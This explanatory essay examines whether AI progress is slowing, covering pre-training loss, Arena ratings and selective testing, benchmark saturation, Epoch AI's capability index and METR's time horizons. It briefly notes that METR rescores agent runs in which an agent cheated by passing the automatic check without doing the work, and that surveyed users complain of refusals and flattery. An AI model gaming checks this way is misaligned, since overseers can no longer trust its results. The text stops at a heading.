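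These models used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's threshold. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less in large models, which have room to learn more. They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, since training at that scale tends to break down. Comparing small models can't capture that benefit. The benefit also somewhat blurs the distinction between size and algorithms, since some of the best algorithms let developers train bigger models.

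Efficiency gains are subject to the same scaling law. A method that makes training ten times more efficient has the same effect as ten times the compute, so it also lowers the loss by 11%. Researchers have to keep multiplying efficiency to keep cutting the loss at a steady rate, though they can do this without multiplying the electricity bill. The 2020 formula can't predict whether money, data and ideas will last long enough for the trend to continue.

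### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit on AI development mainly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains there. Several models in his article have almost the same loss but very different abilities. The scores below, which oaoage lists, are on AECI, a capability index with values close to the ECI's.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
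|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of the best reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses.

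The table also shows that Orion, released as GPT-4.5, was a substantial improvement for a model without reasoning training. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which had come out nine months earlier. It disappointed people partly because OpenAI had already achieved a larger gain more cheaply with o1, a reasoning model that scored five points higher than GPT-4.5.

A very capable model can also have a terrible loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine one that can never produce the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still do almost any job. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right,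 ability could keep rising for some time even if pre-training stopped improving tomorrow.

Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Small changes in loss can also matter more than they appear to. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 40% to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, those improvements multiply, and the probability the model assigns to the actual passage becomes about three million times higher. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 was the one that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

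The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted it would happen at 0.76. The capability indexes didn't track the loss in 2026 either. METR researchers noticed that OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while the ECI did not. They tentatively attribute this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

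Making language models bigger does bring diminishing returns, which make it very expensive to improve a model by size alone. But diminishing returns don't show when ability will plateau. To predict that from a scaling law, a forecaster would need to know how low the loss can go and what a model near that limit could do. Pachocki himself lists the unknown limit among the problems with his proposal, and so far developers have learned how loss relates to ability only after training the models.

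## Are everyday chatbot answers still getting better?

People who say that chatbots have stalled usually mean the answers to their everyday questions, which training loss and mathematics tests don't measure directly. The largest record of how people rate such answers comes from Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. The best models on its main text leaderboard have improved much more slowly in 2026 than in earlier years. This is the best evidence for a chatbot plateau, although part of the slowdown may be due to voters not noticing some improvements.

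### How blind votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, sees two answers from unnamed models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. By 22 November 2026, people had cast 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

A model's average win rate would be a poor score because it ignores the strength of the opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out. A weak model could win 80% of its votes by meeting only weaker ones. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the ratings as the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard way to predict which of two outcomes will happen. A program searches for the set of ratings that best predicts all the recorded votes. One model's chance of beating another then depends only on D, its lead in rating points:

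win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

The share of votes a model wins against a rival is again a logistic function, this time of its lead in points, with a ceiling of 100% and its midpoint at a lead of zero. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of the votes, one with a 52-point lead about 57%, and one with a 159-point lead about 71%.

Arena ratings have no maximum, unlike scores on a 100-question exam. Progress on the leaderboard stops when voters no longer prefer newer models' answers. That could happen because the answers have stopped improving, or because voters can't tell that they have improved.

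### The best ratings since late 2025

Researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of earlier leading models and found a rise of about 159 points a year. At that pace, each year's best chatbot would win 71% of its votes against the previous year's best. Obegi (2026), who runs an AI hedge fund, argued in February 2026 that gains this fast were over. He found that the top rating was rising by about 44 points a quarter in early 2025, 18 by late 2025 and 13 in February 2026. At 13 points a quarter, or 52 a year, the yearly win rate would fall to 57%.

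The table extends the record to November 2026. The ratings come from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), Obegi, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) and Arena (2026). The last column shows what the best model's rating would have been if the older line had continued.

| Date | Highest-rated model | Rating | Older trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (joint first) | 1,451 | 1,437 |
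| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 | 1,459 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1,505 | 1,490 |
| 2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,509 | 1,563 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,612 |

The December list gives only company names, but the top model was almost certainly Gemini 3 Pro. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that it joined the text leaderboard on 18 November.

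Obegi's smooth decline from 44 to 18 to 13 is hard to find in these numbers. The top rating rose by 40 points in seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, when by his account it was slowing down. When he published his article, the leader was still slightly above the older line. Most of the slowdown came afterwards. From February to August the top rating rose by about 4 points, less than the margin of error, and by November it was 85 points below the line. The exact shortfall is uncertain because Arena has changed its methods since researchers fitted the line, but the difference in slope is too large for those changes to explain.

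From December 2025 to November 2026 the gain was 36 points, or about 9 a quarter. The newer leader would win about 55% of its votes against the older one. Obegi's own figures give a longer comparison. He has the top rating rising from about 1,274 in March 2023 to 1,505 in February 2026, an average of 79 points a year. The latest year's gain was less than half of that. (He also describes the rise as an 18% improvement, but percentages mean as little here as on the ECI. A 231-point lead means winning 79% of the votes.)

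Comparing models on a single day's leaderboard avoids any problem with changes in method. On 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in its high-effort setting still had a rating of 1,503 and ranked seventh out of 427, more than nine months after it joined. The leader was 24 points ahead, so it would beat Opus 4.6, the best chatbot of February, in only about 53 votes out of 100. Since February Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and none was more than 4 points above Opus 4.6.

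The 2026 gains also came almost all at once. In September, Arena had Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 and Opus 4.6 at 1,505, which looked like seven months of almost no progress. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 27 September with 1,509 points, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it within days with 1,525, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 1,528 on 29 October. Argon's rating has since settled at 1,520.

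Everyday answers have therefore not strictly plateaued, but they came close for seven months, and a casual user could easily miss the small gains made over the whole year.

### Rivals drawing level

The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual statistical report on the field, found that the best models of four companies stood within 25 points of each other on Arena. The gap between companies on one date doesn't show how fast any of them is improving, so figures like this are not evidence of a plateau, though people often cite them that way.

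Meta's progress shows how the gap between companies' chatbots can narrow while the chatbots improve. Its best model had a rating of 1,335 in December 2025, 156 points behind the leader. By November 2026 its new model, Muse Wonder, had a rating of 1,512, only 15 points behind. For someone who used only Meta's models, that was a gain of about 177 points, enough for the new model to win 73% of its votes against the old one. The top rating rose by 36 points in the same period, so the gap narrowed mainly because Meta improved so much.

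The gaps between companies can also widen again. OpenAI's best model was 34 points behind the leader in December 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI had no model in the top 15, so it was at least 34 points behind the leader, while Google, Meta and Anthropic were within 20 points of each other.

Cheap models are catching up too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was joint first in October 2025 but ranked 95th thirteen months later. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was among the models above it, with a rating of 1,481, and Arena describes it as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. People who use free or inexpensive chatbots could therefore be seeing faster improvement than the top of the leaderboard suggests, provided that companies offer them these models.

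### Whether votes hide progress

Changes to Arena's method are the easiest explanation to rule out. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it converts into comparisons. These chats have longer and harder questions and more coding. They also bias results towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies, but Arena corrects for both. Opus 4.6's rating barely changed, from about 1,505 points in February to 1,505 in August and 1,503 in November. It should have fallen noticeably if any of these changes had pushed down ratings at the top.

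A more serious possibility is that many questions are too easy to separate the leading models. If two chatbots give good recipes for lentil soup, voters will choose more or less at random. Suppose the leading models are equally good on 80% of questions, and the November leader wins 67% of the votes on the other 20%. Its overall win rate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 67%, or 53.4%. That is almost exactly the observed result against Opus 4.6, even though the lead would be about 120 points on the hard questions alone.

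Arena's data give this explanation mixed support. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard based on the hardest 5.5% of users' prompts, and reported that these prompts separate the models more sharply. We would expect this if easy prompts were hiding differences, but it doesn't show that newer models are pulling ahead faster on hard prompts. The software and IT category, which contains a third of all votes, provides evidence against the explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Opus 4.6 there by 12 points (1,549 to 1,537), half its lead on the full leaderboard (Arena, 2026). If easy prompts for recipes and letters were hiding the progress since February, the lead should be larger on technical questions.

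But software questions in a chat window may be fairly easy, and voters may never run the code. Models differ more when voters can see the result. IT之家 reports that 37 points separated first and fourth place on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages in early August, compared with 12 on the text leaderboard that week. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the web-page ranking but wasn't among the top four for text.

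The ratings also depend on voters' taste. Arena corrects its text ratings for the style of the answers, but the corrected ratings still measure preference rather than accuracy. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 101st, above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (108th), GPT-5 (113th) and reasoning model o3 (119th), even though all three are far better than GPT-4o at hard problems. These rankings are consistent with the petition to bring back GPT-4o, and they suggest that many other people would have agreed in a blind comparison with those who found GPT-5 disappointing in conversation.

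GPT-6 Astra is an even starker case, since it has succeeded in research-level mathematics. It joined the text leaderboard in September 2026 and was outside the top 15 in November, so its rating was at least 10 points below that of Opus 4.6, a model from February. Arena may be failing to detect ability. It is equally possible that skill in research-level mathematics does very little to improve answers to the questions most people ask, in which case the voters are judging those answers correctly. Either way, a flat Arena rating is weak evidence that the underlying model has stopped improving.

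### Selective testing

The most damaging criticism of Arena is that some companies could choose which of their results to publish. Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

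Publishing only the best score inflates the rating even if every test is fair. Versions of a model differ slightly, and each measured rating depends partly on luck, so the highest of ten scores probably comes from a version that was lucky as well as good. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points. The top rating rose by less than that in the thirteen months from October 2025.

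Large developers also received more data to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data because their models appeared in so many comparisons, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard.

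Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in a podcast interview that tuning for Arena affects a model's ranking. He said the Llama version Meta released had "no tuning for that at all, so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Selective testing raises ratings, so it could make progress appear to slow if it inflated earlier gains more than recent ones. A company gets a one-time boost when it starts testing ten versions instead of one, or when it first trains on Arena data. Once every leading company does both, these boosts stop adding to the yearly gain. In September 2025, Arena also began marking the score of a model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough fresh votes. Some of the 159 points a year may have been inflation that has since stopped, in which case the real slowdown is smaller than it looks. Nobody has measured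 how much of the earlier rise was inflation.

Arena has since grown from a university project into a business. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Independent audits are more important now that Arena has a commercial interest in its relations with the industry whose models it ranks.

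### Conversations scored on results

Some studies score a conversation by what it achieves rather than by which answer people like. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes one that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

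This kind of task resembles a worried person's conversation with a chatbot much more than a mathematics exam does. But Microsoft's system is a specialised product that works on simulated cases, and diagnosing a patient who describes symptoms badly is harder than working from a case file.

Persuasion is another ability that can be measured. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

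Both studies show that conversational AI can outperform skilled people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it got stuck at a mediocre level. But they compare AI with humans, and detecting a trend would require comparing older and newer models on the same cases. A system could have beaten the physicians by the same margin a year earlier and not improved since.

The persuasion result also raises a problem for Arena. Voters who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how convincing it sounds, so a model could gain votes by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The ratings may therefore overstate progress on some questions while missing it on others.

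### Are chatbots good enough already?

A popular explanation for the slowdown is that chatbots already do what most people want. Altman's remark about saturation can be read this way, and Mollick takes the same view of simple requests. Obegi compares the language model to a brick that is "good enough" and expects most of the remaining value to come from what companies build with it. He also thinks better models will become uneconomic. He estimates that training a leading model cost $500 million in early 2026 and would cost $1.2 billion a year later, for an expected gain of 6 Arena points.

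A six-point lead would mean a win rate of less than 51%, and nobody would pay $1.2 billion for that alone. But the calculation assigns the whole cost of training to Arena points. The same training run also produces any gains in coding, mathematics and long tasks, most of which hardly affect the text leaderboard. Higher-rated models also don't always cost users more. Arena lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $8 per million tokens and Opus 4.6 at $20.

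Users' complaints are a more direct test of whether chatbots are good enough. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. They received 170 answers to a question about the most frustrating limitation:

| Complaint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Made-up facts or sources | 22.4% |
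| Refusals and censorship | 15.3% |
| Forgetting earlier parts of the conversation | 10.0% |
| Usage limits | 8.8% |
| Slow responses | 8.2% |
| Ignoring instructions | 7.6% |
| Wordiness | 7.6% |
| Repetition | 5.9% |
| Poor reasoning | 4.7% |
| Flattery and agreeing too easily | 2.9% |

Roughly half of the answers concern failures that a more capable model could reduce, such as made-up facts, forgetting and ignored instructions, so chatbots were not good enough for these users. Another third concern refusals, usage limits and speed, which depend largely on company policy and computing budgets. A smarter model could leave all three unchanged, or make usage limits and speed worse if it reasons for longer.

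Only 4.7% complained about poor reasoning, the ability that reasoning models were built to improve. Much of the progress since 2024 has therefore addressed a problem that few of these users named as their main one. Made-up facts were the most common complaint, even though most of these users used chatbots every day and presumably knew how to get good answers from them.

Satisfaction ratings were also modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's users gave it an average of 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both got 3.78. Gemini got 3.51, even though Google had a model in first or joint first place on Arena around that time. The difference between Gemini and the others could be due to chance, but there is no evidence in the survey that leading on Arena made users happier. Paying ChatGPT users were only slightly more satisfied than free users (3.87 versus 3.72), and that difference could also be due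 to chance.

Expectations seem to matter more than the choice of product. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had switched from another chatbot rated it 2.82. That gap is many times larger than the gap between paying and free users. It may partly reflect who chooses to switch, but it also suggests that satisfaction could stay flat while answers improve, because people who get used to better answers may expect more.

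The survey covers a small group of technology enthusiasts at one moment, so it can't show whether complaints are becoming rarer. The researchers also sorted the answers into themes themselves, without an independent check, and advise treating the counts as rough. Repeating the survey with the models of late 2026 would be more informative about everyday progress than a gain of a few more points on Arena, especially if made-up facts were still the most common complaint.

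## Does a flattening test score mean a flattening ability?

Arena ratings have no maximum, but most of the evidence on AI progress comes from tests that do. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. When scores level off, the models may have stopped improving, or they may already be getting almost every question right.

### How steady progress produces an S-curve

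Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its test score is the logistic function of its ability, so an ability of 0 gives a score of 50%.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the past year (points) | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2 | 12% | | 0.14 |
| 1 | -1 | 27% | 15 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
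| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 |

Growth in ability never slowed, but the scores follow an S-curve. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 7, so a chart of the scores would seem to show a plateau approaching. Each year of progress brings harder questions within reach, and most questions on a test like this one are moderately difficult. One more unit of ability therefore adds 23 right answers out of every 100 in the middle years, but only 7 in the last year, because the test contains few questions that hard.

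The last column, the number of right answers per wrong answer, doesn't flatten. It multiplies by about 2.7 every year. Its natural logarithm, called the log-odds, equals the ability in the second column. In log-odds, going from 88% to 95% is as big a step as going from 50% to 73%.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack essay from March 2026, examines four charts in which Ethan Mollick had drawn exponential curves through percentage scores. One curve, for GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of human experts, was due to pass 100% around 21 April. The author rightly objects that no score can do that, and that a logistic curve suits such data better. Any score with a maximum has to bend eventually, whether or not the models stall, yet the essay takes the logistic shape as evidence that AI itself will improve more slowly and level off. The author considers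 that the maximum may explain the bend in one near-saturated test, but still infers a slowdown in AI from GDPval because its latest gain, 12 points, was smaller than the earlier ones.

### Tests near the top and near the bottom

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are now near the maximum. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models match or exceed the human level on it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored within about 1 point of each other on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers per question, so the original test didn't show most of the difference between them.

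MMLU-Pro soon had the same problem. In early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91%. OpenAI's o1 ranked third with 89.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 87.4%, even though GPT-5.2 came out a year later and scores more than 10 points higher on the ECI. This is benchmark saturation, where the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

A test can become saturated in less than three years. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023. Experts scored 81% on it, OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in late 2024, and the best score in 2025 was 93%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 because it was saturated, and added a test built around office projects that last several weeks.

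Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,700 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects, started near the bottom of the curve. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose by 30 points in a year, from under 10% to 38.3%. If the score is a logistic function of ability, ability rose by about 1.9 units. Two more years at the same pace would add 43 points in the first year and 16 in the second. Journalists could therefore report a breakthrough one year and a slowdown the next while the models improved at a constant rate.

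### Errors in the questions

Scores can also flatten because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that such errors can hold scores below 100%.

If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 90%. The scores in the table above would then end at 79% and 86% instead of 88% and 95%. The errors would also distort the log-odds correction. An analyst who didn't know about them would calculate yearly gains in ability that shrink from 0.98 to 0.45, though the true gain is 1 every year. So when scores bunch together at a level such as 90%, someone has to check the questions that models still get wrong by hand before drawing any conclusion about the models.

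Published error rates may also overstate how many of a test's questions are bad. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of 50 flagged items that were flagged correctly. If that is the meaning here, reviewers confirmed errors in 21 of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions. The 42% would then measure how well the flagging works, and the share of bad questions in the whole test could be far lower.

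### Putting models and tests on one scale

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, a score of 40% on the new test can't be compared directly with 90% on the old one. Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by placing students' abilities and questions' difficulties on the same scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each question also has a slope, which sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

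Ho and colleagues adapted the method to AI by treating each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. If two tests both have a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% on the first is 2 units above that test's difficulty, as in the table above. If it scores 27% on the second, it is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the second test is 3 units harder. A later model may get nearly everything right on the easier test, but its score on the harder one still places it on the common scale.

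The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise over time isn't built into it. Epoch AI uses the same basic formula for the ECI, which has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

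Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much the slope matters. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the other two follow from the formula.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
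| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The same models therefore appear to leap and then plateau on ARC-AGI, but to improve slowly and fairly evenly on WeirdML.

A single score for each model hides differences between subjects. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating photographs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate indexes for math and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The difficulty of very new tests is also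 uncertain, because almost every model scores near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method makes these tests look harder than they are.

### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

On the ECI, reasoning models have improved faster than models without reasoning (14 points a year compared with 6). Ho and colleagues had already found signs of an acceleration. When they fitted a trend with a single bend, the best fit placed the bend in spring 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But the same procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

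Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a stricter test. It covers four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can finish
- an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML results

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning, and a third allowed a single bend wherever it best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its error on the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six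 months.

Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The separate lines did best across these three measures. They show a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then progress two to three times as fast as before. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact form of the acceleration is unclear. The conclusions held when the researchers prepared the data in four different ways, such as counting only the companies' main numbered releases.

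For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The study is therefore weak evidence about tasks like advising a tenant or editing an essay, and it doesn't conflict with the much slower gains on Arena.

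The analysis also wasn't designed to find a ceiling. None of the eight curves levels off smoothly, and only the ones made of straight segments could have shown progress slowing. The researchers also knew when reasoning models had arrived, which helped them choose where to put the break between the lines. A forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known that a break was coming.

### The trend since the summer of 2026

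Epoch AI later fitted its 14-point line to the record-setting reasoning models up to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Scores from models released since then can be used to test the line. None had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. GPT-6 Astra, which joined Arena's leaderboard in September, scored 166, within the line's range of 165.3 to 166.1 for that month.

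The match looks excellent, but the comparison is only accurate to about a point, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rose from 161.1 to 162 between the two sets of figures. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the new leaders on the ECI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On another index, the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra had barely improved on its predecessor, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

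The ECI line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, and Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model on that date runs from 165 to 175. With a range this wide, a real slowdown could go unnoticed for a while. Even if progress had stopped at 166 in September, the record would have stayed within the range until the end of December.

### The problem of the scale

All these comparisons of speed assume that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. That is hard to justify, because ability has no natural unit like the metre or the second. For example, in the table at the beginning, the same test results give an ability that rises in a straight line, a number of right answers per wrong answer that grows exponentially, and a score that follows an S-curve. All three put the six years in the same order, and nothing in the results makes one of them the true measure.

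Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, in the sense that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon grows sevenfold every year. The same models' progress can therefore be linear in ECI points and exponential in time horizon.

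The ECI's units come from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, and that benchmarks differ only in difficulty and slope. Real tests may not fit that curve. If the last few questions on a test are far harder than the rest, going from 88% to 95% takes much more ability than the formula implies.

This especially weakens the comparison between 6 and 14 points a year. The record-setting models without reasoning scored between 126 and 138, and those with reasoning scored between 137 and 162, so the two groups hardly overlap. If points above 137 are easier to gain, some of the acceleration is an artefact of the scale. The tests also changed at about the same time. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, and many of them involve mathematics, code or long chains of steps. Adding such tests may have shifted the index towards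 what reasoning models do best. The result for WeirdML, a single test with one kind of task, fits this explanation and Epoch AI's own equally well.

Conclusions that depend only on the order of the models hold under any change of scale. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GPT-5, and GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4, however the distances between them are stretched. Time lags also stay the same. Models without reasoning took until February 2025 to match o1-mini's score from September 2024. Results on a test that stayed the same, such as o1's large lead over GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics exam, hold too.

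A complete halt would also show up on every scale, because stretching a scale leaves equal scores equal. The ECI shows no such halt in the reasoning era. Since September 2024, a new model has set a record at least every four months or so. Some of these gains are smaller than the margin of error, but the total gain is far larger than that margin.

Claims about the pace of progress are less secure because they depend on the chosen scale. This is true of "twice as fast" and "exponential", and also of "slowing down" when models are still improving. Anyone who claims that chatbots are slowing down therefore has to name the scale and explain why equal steps on it matter equally. Stronger evidence of a plateau would be a long period in which new models failed to beat old ones on tests with many valid questions still unsolved.

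## How fast is the length of task that AI agents can finish growing?

Ability has no natural unit, so METR, the research group that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, measures agents in hours of human work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to finish at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best model of early 2023 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and by the autumn of 2026 the best had reached about a working week. This growth is the main evidence that agents are still advancing quickly, although its pace is better established than the time horizons themselves.

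### From timed experts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts with a set of tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The set that METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, fixing the program that steers a four-wheeled robot, takes about 30 hours, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. An automatic check marks the result of each task as a pass or a fail.

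METR times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no usable times, perhaps because nobody succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%.

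Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times without help. METR's staff review the runs and rescore any in which they find that the agent cheated by passing the check without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This curve runs along task length rather than calendar time, so it has nothing to do with whether AI progress will level off. In a simplified form, it is

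success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and a program finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

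METR's first figures for GPT-5, which the LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a slope of about 0.81, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a human needs | GPT-5's expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
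| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours or half a minute, depending on how reliable it has to be. The half-minute figure is only what the formula implies. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Common misreadings

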